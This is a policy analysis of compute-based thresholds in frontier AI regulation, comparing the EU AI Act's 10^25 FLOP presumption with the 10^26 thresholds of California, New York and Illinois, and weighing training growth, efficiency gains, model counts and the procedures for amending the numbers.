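In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a June 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating mainly companies rather than individual models. They suggested that a developer's duties could depend on its annual spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks that concern them come from a company's overall conduct, such as how it protects its research from theft or uses unreleased models internally. A rule that applies only once a particular model crosses a compute threshold can miss these risks, especially when developers improve capabilities with methods that add little to training compute.

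A test based on AI research spending would suit this purpose better than the $500 million revenue test. It would cover a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no customers, and leave out a large retailer that spends little on AI. It also would not depend on the cost of any single training run, so a developer could not escape it by using cheaper chips unless its total spending also fell. But officials would need rules on which salaries, chips and data centres count as AI research, and companies could classify their spending to stay below the threshold.

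The Working Group's warning about small developers also applies to this proposal. A company that spends too little to qualify could still build a dangerous model, perhaps by distilling someone else's or by training on specialised biological data. Supporters of company-based rules can answer that the largest spenders are likely to reach new dangerous abilities first, and that governments can keep separate rules for particular models or uses. This answer is persuasive when an ability first appears, but less so a year or two later, when smaller companies can reproduce it cheaply.

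The state laws combine the two approaches, with compute as the first condition and company revenue as the second. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea than the current law is. Under that draft, one model above 10^26 operations made its developer a large developer, and the duties could then extend to the company's other foundation models. The developer had to explain which of them it left out of its safety protocol and how it decided. The September amendments limited the duties to frontier models, so a large frontier developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a smaller model with the same dangerous ability, even though the company already has the staff and procedures to assess it.

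### Small European providers have no revenue exemption

The EU's AI Act has neither a revenue test nor a cost test for systemic-risk status. When the Commission considers designating a model, it can use the estimated cost of training as one indication of how much compute the model used, but a run above 10^25 FLOP triggers the presumption however little it costs. On the assumptions used above, such a run costs about $14 million, which a start-up could pay after one successful funding round.

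France's Mistral AI has probably been in this position. Outside estimates put the training compute of its Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. A European provider of a model that large has to notify the Commission and meet the same four additional duties as Google or OpenAI. The Act's recitals call for obligations proportionate to the type of provider and simpler ways for small companies to comply, but these can only reduce the paperwork, not remove the duties.

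Small providers also face larger maximum fines relative to their turnover. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 million, 3% is only €600,000, so the maximum is €15 million, or three-quarters of a year's sales. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate and would be unlikely to go that far for a first mistake. An American start-up with the same turnover that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations has no duties under the three state frontier laws, but it takes on the full systemic-risk duties if it offers the model in the EU.

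## What the fixed numbers catch as training grows and becomes more efficient

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. Developers have since carried out larger training runs, which makes the fixed threshold stricter because more models cross it each year, including models further and further behind the best. But developers also get more ability out of each operation, which makes the threshold looser because a model can stay below it and still match one that was above it in 2023.

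### Growth and efficiency over three years

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In July Epoch AI gave a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest runs grows 125-fold in three years. Google's Gemini Ultra, by outside estimates the largest model of December 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so on this trend the largest run of December 2026 would take about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about 600 times the EU threshold and 60 times the state threshold.

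The hardware for such a run exists. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, the data centre would perform 10^26 operations in under two days and 6 × 10^27 in about four months.

Better algorithmic efficiency has the opposite effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. At sixfold a year, it takes about 4.6 × 10^22. Even at a constant $2 per chip-hour, the computing cost drops from about $14 million to roughly $500,000 at the slower rate and $64,000 at the faster one.

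Lawmakers could correct for only one of these trends. By now, they would have had to raise the EU threshold to about 1.25 × 10^27 to keep it at the same distance from the largest runs, or lower it to at most 3.7 × 10^23 to keep covering the same abilities. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the number. The states' definition of catastrophic risk is a reason to lower it, because they define that risk in deaths and dollars, and a model that could help someone kill 50 people is no safer when better models exist.

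### How fast efficiency improves

The efficiency trend is much less certain than the growth in compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) surveyed the published estimates and found error margins that stretched from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He adds that he might give a different guess on another day.

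Several central estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency are close to threefold or fourfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum essay, compares three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold, and a study of open models found threefold after removing the effect of falling hardware prices.

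Other estimates differ greatly from these, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that efficiency improves only 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. That leaves out better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the improvement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It follows the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and it includes training after the main run. This kind of catch-up matters most for a compute threshold, since the worry is about developers who reproduce last year's abilities with a fraction of the compute.

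| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Compute after three years for what took 10^25 FLOP | Compute after three years for what took 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | Typical central estimate | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | Illustrative middle value | 4.6 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10^22 | 10^23 |
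| 60-fold | Top of MIRI's range | 4.6 × 10^19 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The 60-fold rate cannot have held for general ability over three years. If it had, training something like a 2023 frontier model would now take 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 32 hours on a single H100, and nobody is known to have done that. At every other rate in the table, a developer could now reproduce the abilities that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and stay below the EU threshold. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would still need more than 10^25 only at the 1.6-fold rate.

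Ho says the estimates vary so much because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend on them. Some researchers therefore fit a line through a handful of models. Others use a statistical model that needs strong assumptions, such as that every company's methods are equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimated. Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which exaggerates the gains. Ho's best example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. From the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's models, he infers a gain of twofold to fivefold a year.

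Some of the gain may also be out of reach for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, starts from an estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. It accounts for less than 100-fold of that at small scales, and its further experiments suggest that much of the rest appears only as training runs get larger. In one comparison, which Ho describes, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. On this account, efficiency improved about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP. Dividing 10^25 by 27 would then overstate the efficiency gain available to a developer with a small budget. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the 10^23 figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

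### Model counts in 2025 and what is missing for 2026

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it cannot rule out that another 22 did too. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. One of these is for Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch based on the model's parameter count and the size of its training dataset. For many others, Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, have no compute figure.

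Only xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) have estimates above 10^26 on the list. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative, and the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Grok 4, which is not on the list, took about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, could be above or below the state threshold. The list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, but if that estimate is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses an illustrative cost of $200 million for the model's main training run. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, that would also buy 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

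The number of models above the EU threshold probably did not jump suddenly in spring 2026, although two posts on a vendor's blog made it seem so. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) credited Epoch with a count of 12 in April, and its *Frontier Compute Grew 44x Annually* (2026) credited Epoch with a count of more than 30 in May, less than two weeks later. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates the count of over 30 to June 2025. The 33 models on the list come from 12 developers, so the April post most likely reported the number of developers as the number of models. The May post had no working link to its source, and it gave a growth rate of 44-fold a year, while Epoch's is fivefold.

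Epoch AI's list was still online in November 2026, but its newest models date from the middle of 2025. *AI software progress* shows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leading Epoch AI's capabilities index in September 2026, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, yet neither company appears to have published its model's training compute. In July 2026 the largest training run for which Epoch AI had a figure was still that of Grok 4, then a year old. The new laws have done little to fill this gap, since neither California nor the EU makes developers' compute figures public. A run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP may have taken place by now, but the only evidence for it is a trend line and the existence of a suitable data centre.

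### Forecasts to 2028 and beyond

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip prices and run length. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below it much as they had been since 2010. In the median projection, about 10 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If investment levels off, the 2030 figure is 61, and in a boom it is 528.

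The growth rate provides a quick check on the figure of 30. If compute grows fivefold a year, it rises tenfold in about 17 months, so about as many models should exceed the state threshold as exceeded the EU threshold 17 months earlier. Epoch counted just over 30 models above 10^25 in June 2025, which implies about 30 above 10^26 in November 2026. This estimate holds only if the growth continued, and the companies have not published the figures that would confirm it.

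Regulators could face more models than this, because Epoch counts training runs rather than releases. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 therefore count as one model. Epoch also includes only notable models, such as those that were the best of their time or that many researchers cited. A fixed threshold far below the largest runs would cover many ordinary models that Epoch leaves out.

In a separate 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning used Epoch's data on models released from 2017 to 2023 to model how later releases would be distributed by training compute, and estimated how many would exceed each threshold. They expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. They also expected each year to add more models than the year before.

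Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Under this threshold, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. If the largest run were Grok 3, for example, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure reach that level, and GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 all fall short.

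A relative threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable, and it would suit the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. But applying it requires knowing how large the largest run was. A start-up planning a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP could not be sure whether the rules applied to it if a competitor was secretly training a model with ten times as much compute. The threshold would also rise every time a company set a new record, even though older abilities would take less and less compute to reproduce.

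### Better models with less training compute

For years the best model was usually also one of the largest. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, and on that pattern GPT-5's main training run would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. In September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release, Epoch AI concluded that the model had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks such as coding.

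The explanation is a change in what companies do after pre-training. Until 2024 they typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for everything that followed. Then they learned to train reasoning models, which made extra post-training worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. A developer that once needed 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 of post-training could then get the same performance with 10^25 and 10^24. The total falls from 1.01 × 10^26, just above the state threshold, to 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU one. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and the reduction varies by benchmark.

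GPT-5 was part of a longer pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, or less than about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 3 exceeded 10^26, but Ho thinks that both it and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. OpenAI may not have used less compute in total to develop GPT-5, because Epoch thinks it ran more experiments, which the EU count leaves out.

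Reasoning models also shift some computation from training to use. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, so a 500-token answer from a model with 37 billion active parameters takes about 3.7 × 10^13 operations. Generating 20,000 tokens of reasoning first takes about 40 times as many, and making 50 such attempts and keeping the best takes about 2,000 times as many, but the model's training compute stays the same. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts this among the main gaps in current thresholds, since users can change how risky a model is without further training. Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks the step to reasoning models was as large an improvement as the invention of the transformer.

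DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known capable model below both thresholds. In January 2025, it nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) gives a training compute of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

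Distillation can pass on such abilities with even less compute. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 62% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while R1 scored 71.5%. The gap on competition mathematics was only three percentage points. Ho estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of training. Training a model of that size on that many tokens takes less than 10^21 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the roughly 3.5 × 10^24 used to train the original Qwen model.

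Distillation has limits, however. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34% on GPQA, and distilled models often do worse on tasks that need broad knowledge. Ho thinks distillation lets a developer match a wide range of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. He also points out that companies with the most compute can copy their rivals' techniques and apply them to larger runs. On this view, compute still largely determines who builds the best model, but it is a much weaker guide to who can build a good one a few months later. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

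Training runs may have started growing again. Post-training compute was rising so fast in 2025 that it would soon have made up a large share of the total, and developers could then improve models further only by using more compute overall. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. But more compute doesn't seem to explain all recent progress. According to Globaia's summary, METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic from the inside from August to October 2026 and found that its models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation and attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems helping the researchers.

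### The dispute between Hooker and Heim and Koessler

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her argument that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". If small models can outperform larger ones released a year or two earlier, and users can make them more capable without retraining, a threshold chosen in 2023 will soon cover the wrong models.

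The most developed defence of compute thresholds is Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). Heim and Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as a first filter because officials can apply it before a model exists and outsiders can check it. Few other measures offer both. They argue that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and that the results of that examination should determine what the developer has to do. They would add capability tests to compute thresholds, and they call the argument over which is better "misguided". They also expect regulators to update the numbers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from Governor Newsom's Working Group, similarly calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and says lawmakers should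 be able to replace the metric itself as well as the number.

Neither side thinks that a fixed number measures danger. They disagree about whether a filter that makes mistakes is still worth having, which depends on how often it is wrong and whether anyone checks the models it misses.

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds fits the EU better than the three states, because the EU can correct the threshold's mistakes through its rebuttal and designation procedures. The states have no such procedures, so the number alone determines whether a model is covered, which is close to the use of thresholds that Hooker warned about.

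Heim and Koessler suggest "effective compute" as a promising replacement. It multiplies a model's training compute by the gain in efficiency since a chosen starting date, so a model that used 10^24 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient would count as 10^25. This would solve the efficiency problem in principle, but the 80% range that Ho gives for annual progress compounds over three years to between 8-fold and 125,000-fold. That range leaves too much room for argument for a court to apply the threshold.

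### How well the objections hold at 10^25

The evidence supports both the complaint that the EU's fixed threshold covers too much and the complaint that it misses capable models. GPT-4 is above the threshold, and so is Inflection-2.5, a chatbot model from early 2024, if Epoch's compute estimate is slightly too low. Neither is close to the best models of 2026. Colossus 2 could finish a training run at the threshold in less than five hours. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed investors and competitors in January 2025, used less than half the threshold amount of compute.

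The excess is still manageable, because 33 models from 12 developers are not many for a regulator to supervise. It will be harder to defend if Kumar and Manning are right and the number passes 100 by the end of 2028. The gap below the threshold is the more serious problem today. The Commission could close it by designating models, but it has to find them first, and efficiency gains keep increasing the number it would have to check.

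Even so, the 10^25 threshold has served part of the purpose that Heim and Koessler gave it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all have models above it in Epoch's list, so it brought every leading American developer to the Commission's attention. It is better for identifying companies that can train at large scale than for identifying which of their models are dangerous.

### How well they hold at 10^26

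Epoch's published figures put at most three models above the state threshold in 2025, and one of those figures was a guess, so the threshold did not cover too many models. The objection that it covers too few is much stronger than it is for the EU threshold. Most of the best models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, were probably below 10^26. When California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, OpenAI's newest flagship had probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which was near the threshold. The most capable model on the market may therefore not have been a "frontier model" under the law.

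A single training run above the threshold brings a company under the law, but its models trained below the threshold stay exempt from transparency reports. If xAI followed Grok 4 with a better model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, it would remain a large frontier developer but would not have to publish a transparency report for the new model.

Larger training runs in 2026 may have brought the best models under the state laws, but only the companies know how much compute they used. If GPT-6 Astra and its competitors took several times 10^26 operations, the laws now cover them, and the number of covered models will soon grow as it did in the EU. If developers instead kept improving smaller models through post-training and longer reasoning, some of the best may still be exempt.

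## Who can change the thresholds, and what has been done

The European Commission can change the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP without new legislation, by adopting a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. In California, New York and Illinois, only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold. Neither threshold appears to have changed by early December 2026, although in July 2025 France, Germany and several AI researchers were asking the Commission to revise its threshold.

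### The Commission's power to amend the EU threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Act gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could call for a change. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of high-impact capabilities.

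The Commission could justify lowering the threshold because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. It could also justify raising the threshold, since more efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper and more companies can afford them. Or it could argue that no change is necessary yet.

It would be hard to force the Commission to act. Sweden won a similar case in 2015, when the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals. But in that case legislators had set a deadline of 13 December 2013. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so a government that sued would have to prove that a change had become necessary.

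The procedure is in Article 97. Its main parts now have the wording of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. A new threshold would go through these steps:

1. The Commission consults experts from every member state and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
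3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. The act enters into force if neither has objected. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

Parliament can object to a delegated act only by a majority of all its members, and the Council only by a qualified majority, so France and Germany could not block one on their own. Neither institution can amend the act. If the Commission proposed 10^26 and Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, Parliament would have to accept 10^26 or reject it and keep 10^25.

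The Commission's power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the first term ends. Either can revoke the power at any time, although acts already in force would stay valid.

This is fast for legislation but slow compared with the growth in training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs grow about 1.5-fold in three months and 2.2-fold in six. A threshold that matched the largest runs when the Commission adopted it could be about half their size by the time it applied. Article 97 has no urgent procedure for a sudden technical advance.

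The Commission has two other ways to change which models the rules cover. Under Article 52(4), it can use the same kind of delegated act to update the Annex XIII criteria, which it uses to designate models below the threshold. It can also revise its guidelines on which operations count, without the consent of Parliament or the Council. If it stopped counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, the total for the company in the earlier example, which trained its model partly on text from an older model, would fall from 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP to 3.6 × 10^24. The company would no longer have to notify the Commission, even though the threshold would still be 10^25. A court might object to this change, because the Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

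### Pressure on the Commission since July 2025

Before the duties for general-purpose models began, the Commission already planned to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that it intended to brief member states on 18 September 2025 at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act. France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has a rebuttal procedure, so they presumably wanted one that providers could use more easily.

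These groups wanted a change for different reasons. A government that wants relief for its companies needs a higher threshold. A researcher who worries that the current threshold no longer identifies the riskiest models might want a higher one, a lower one or a different test.

No amendment followed whatever the governments heard in September. In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of the secondary legislation it wanted to work on that year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold as a priority and the criteria for systemic risk as "de-prioritised", though it was uncertain whether the de-prioritised items were ruled out for 2026. The procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models were first on the Commission's list.

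That order of work helps address the complaint that the threshold covers too many models. It helps less with the complaint that efficient models fall below it, because raising the threshold makes that problem worse and the Commission would need good designation criteria to compensate.

By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a new threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months and described a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. That conflict was sharp that spring because the Commission would gain the power to fine providers in August, and some companies had already spent money preparing for duties that a higher threshold would have removed.

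### What the EU changed in 2026 instead

The Commission published a proposal to amend the AI Act on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026), and Parliament and the Council completed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026. Its main purpose was to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment and medical devices.

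The European Union's amending regulation did not change the compute threshold. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56 of the AI Act, so Article 51 keeps its old wording. Annex XIII is also unchanged, although the regulation amends two other annexes and adds a new one. Article 97 was reworded because the Commission gained two more powers to adopt delegated acts, neither of which concerns general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council could have used the same regulation to write 10^26 into the Act. Bertuzzi had reported a year earlier that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of digital rules.

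The regulation does little for European model developers, although France and Germany had lobbied on their behalf. It extends simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines to "small mid-cap" companies, which have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small business. But the simpler paperwork is for high-risk systems, and the lower maximums are for fines under Article 99. Providers of general-purpose models are fined under Article 101. A small laboratory with a model above 10^25 FLOP therefore has the same duties and maximum fine as before.

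The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The amended Act requires the office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU budget. This added work gives the office a stronger practical reason to want fewer models above the threshold.

No draft delegated act on the threshold appears to have been published since then. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025) includes an implementation timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, that lists milestones up to August 2028 and does not mention a new threshold. This is weak evidence, because the timeline covers dates already fixed in law and the Commission can adopt a delegated act whenever it chooses.

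### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department has to recommend whether and how to update them so that:

- "frontier model" applies to foundation models at the frontier of AI development;
- "frontier developer" applies to developers of such models who are at the frontier themselves;
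- "large frontier developer" applies to frontier developers with ample resources.

The department must consider comparable thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and consult academics, industry, the open-source community and public bodies. If a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, the department must align its recommendation with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. It must also look for simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply.

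These criteria favour keeping a compute threshold. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training it, but cannot yet know its benchmark scores or number of users. Compute is also easier to determine than most alternatives. However, outsiders cannot easily verify it, because neither SB 53 nor the other state laws require developers to publish their figures. The department has to judge whether 10^26 still marks the frontier without companies having said how much compute their newest models used. The Commission has better information, because providers give it their own estimates in their notifications.

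The stated aim of covering models "at the frontier" is also a reason to raise the threshold as training runs grow, but SB 53's fixed definition of catastrophic risk is a reason to lower it as algorithms improve. The department could account for both by recommending a higher threshold and a separate test for efficient models, though it would need to find a test that meets the criteria of simplicity and early notice.

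The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which does not have to act on them. Even if the Legislature promptly passes a bill in 2027, it would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the department's first deadline. At the current rate, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow fivefold in that year. The Legislature can make a bill effective immediately only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

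California's legislators had considered quicker ways to change the compute threshold. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency change it from 2027. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, including its 10^26 threshold, by regulation. The final law keeps the yearly review but leaves the decision to the Legislature.

An official with the power to change the threshold could have kept up with the technology more easily, but could also have brought dozens of companies under the law, or released them from it, with little public debate. SB 53 carries penalties, so the Legislature had a reason to keep control over who faces them.

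### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in their definitions, and neither law lets an agency change them. DIGIT, the New York office that receives companies' disclosure statements, can therefore ask a company about its compute but cannot lower the threshold to cover it. The same is true of the Illinois emergency agency and attorney general. Agency rules or guidance might still clarify how to count operations, which matters for a model close to the threshold.

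A legislature can amend a law quickly when it agrees with the governor. Hochul signed New York's original act in December 2025 and a complete set of new definitions just over three months later, in March 2026. The gap was about as long as the shortest normal objection period for an EU delegated act. But she and the legislature had negotiated the changes before she signed the original act, and such agreement is hard to repeat every year.

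The three states would also have to coordinate, because a change by one has limited effect until the others follow. Hochul wanted New York to share a benchmark with California, and Illinois then adopted it too. If California alone raised its threshold to 5 × 10^26, a company with a model at 2 × 10^26 would no longer be covered by California's law but would still be covered by the other two. It would save little work, since the duties are so similar. If California alone lowered its threshold to 5 × 10^25, its law would add companies that neither New York nor Illinois covers.

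### A threshold for the 10 to 20 most advanced models

Erben and colleagues' study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre contains the most detailed proposal for updating the EU threshold. They recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP immediately and then reviewing it twice a year, to cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One of them, Lennart Heim, also co-wrote the defence of compute thresholds discussed earlier.

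At each review, officials would consider how many models the threshold covers, how many they have the staff to evaluate, how much recent models have improved and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. They would have reason to raise the threshold if evaluations kept finding little risk in the covered models, or if there were evidence that society had adapted, for example because other AI models help defend against a capability that was once dangerous.

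Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a non-binding forecast of future thresholds, because a training run takes two to six months and companies need to plan. In one part of the study they favour fixed reviews every six months. In another they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which would react faster but leave companies less certain about future thresholds. The two approaches could be combined if permanent staff prepared each review and called an extra one after a breakthrough.

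Their timetable fits badly with Article 97. They calculate that a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for twofold growth in training compute. But if Parliament or the Council extends the objection period, the new number takes another six months to apply, and by then the next review is due. The Commission would therefore need to plan a full year ahead and allow for fivefold growth. It could avoid repeating the procedure by adopting a formula once, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It is uncertain whether Article 51(3) permits this, since it empowers the Commission to amend thresholds but doesn't mention replacing them with a formula.

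A formula also gives companies a reason to be selective about what they disclose, as Erben and colleagues point out. A laboratory could exempt its own smaller models from the duties by announcing a larger training run. The largest run with a public estimate is still that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If a leading laboratory announced a run of 6 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 6 × 10^26, and every model between the two thresholds would lose its presumption of systemic risk.

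The proposal could keep the number of covered models steady by adjusting for the growth in training runs, but it does not account for better algorithms. Erben and colleagues accept that capabilities first seen in the largest models will become available with less compute. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models that pose little risk. Instead, they rely on the Commission's power to designate efficient models individually.

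This choice depends on what the threshold is for, which Erben and colleagues treat as an open policy question. Officials who want early warning of new capabilities should focus on the largest training runs and raise the threshold, but if they want to supervise every model with a given dangerous capability, they have to lower it as algorithms improve.

Erben and colleagues also identify two developments that would undermine their approach. Algorithms could improve faster than training runs grow, which would require a lower threshold, perhaps with an exemption for older models. Or developers could stop enlarging their base models and get most of their gains from post-training that uses little compute, which would make compute useless as a warning. They saw no sign of the second development, but their expert group finished its work in June 2025. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better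 than GPT-4.5 and probably used less training compute. Training runs may have grown again since, but the assumption that developers will keep enlarging their base models now looks less secure than it did to Erben and colleagues.

### Who gains and what is lost at 10^26

A single increase in the EU threshold to 10^26 would be the easiest reform, and it would match the three states' figure. Based on 2025 data, it would have exempted most of the models now covered. Nearly all the models with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's list fall below 10^26, and xAI's Grok 3 is the clearest exception.

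European laboratories would gain. Mistral could train a model five times as large as Mistral Large 2, for about $139 million in computing costs, before having to notify the Commission. Developers of free and open-source models between the two thresholds would again be exempt from preparing technical documentation and appointing an EU representative. Companies that fine-tune these models would also benefit, because their versions would not inherit systemic-risk status.

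American companies would gain at least as much. On the same estimates, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and the largest model in Google's first Gemini generation would lose their presumption of systemic risk, and GPT-5 probably would too. France and Germany want relief for local firms, but a compute threshold applies equally to a struggling European start-up and one of the world's richest companies. A revenue test would separate them, but the Commission probably could not add one by delegated act, because its power covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators of a model's capabilities.

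The AI Office would have fewer models to evaluate. How much this matters depends on how many models there are. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of the number above 10^25 at three dates from August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. An office that can examine 20 models properly would cope only if the number were near the low end of that range.

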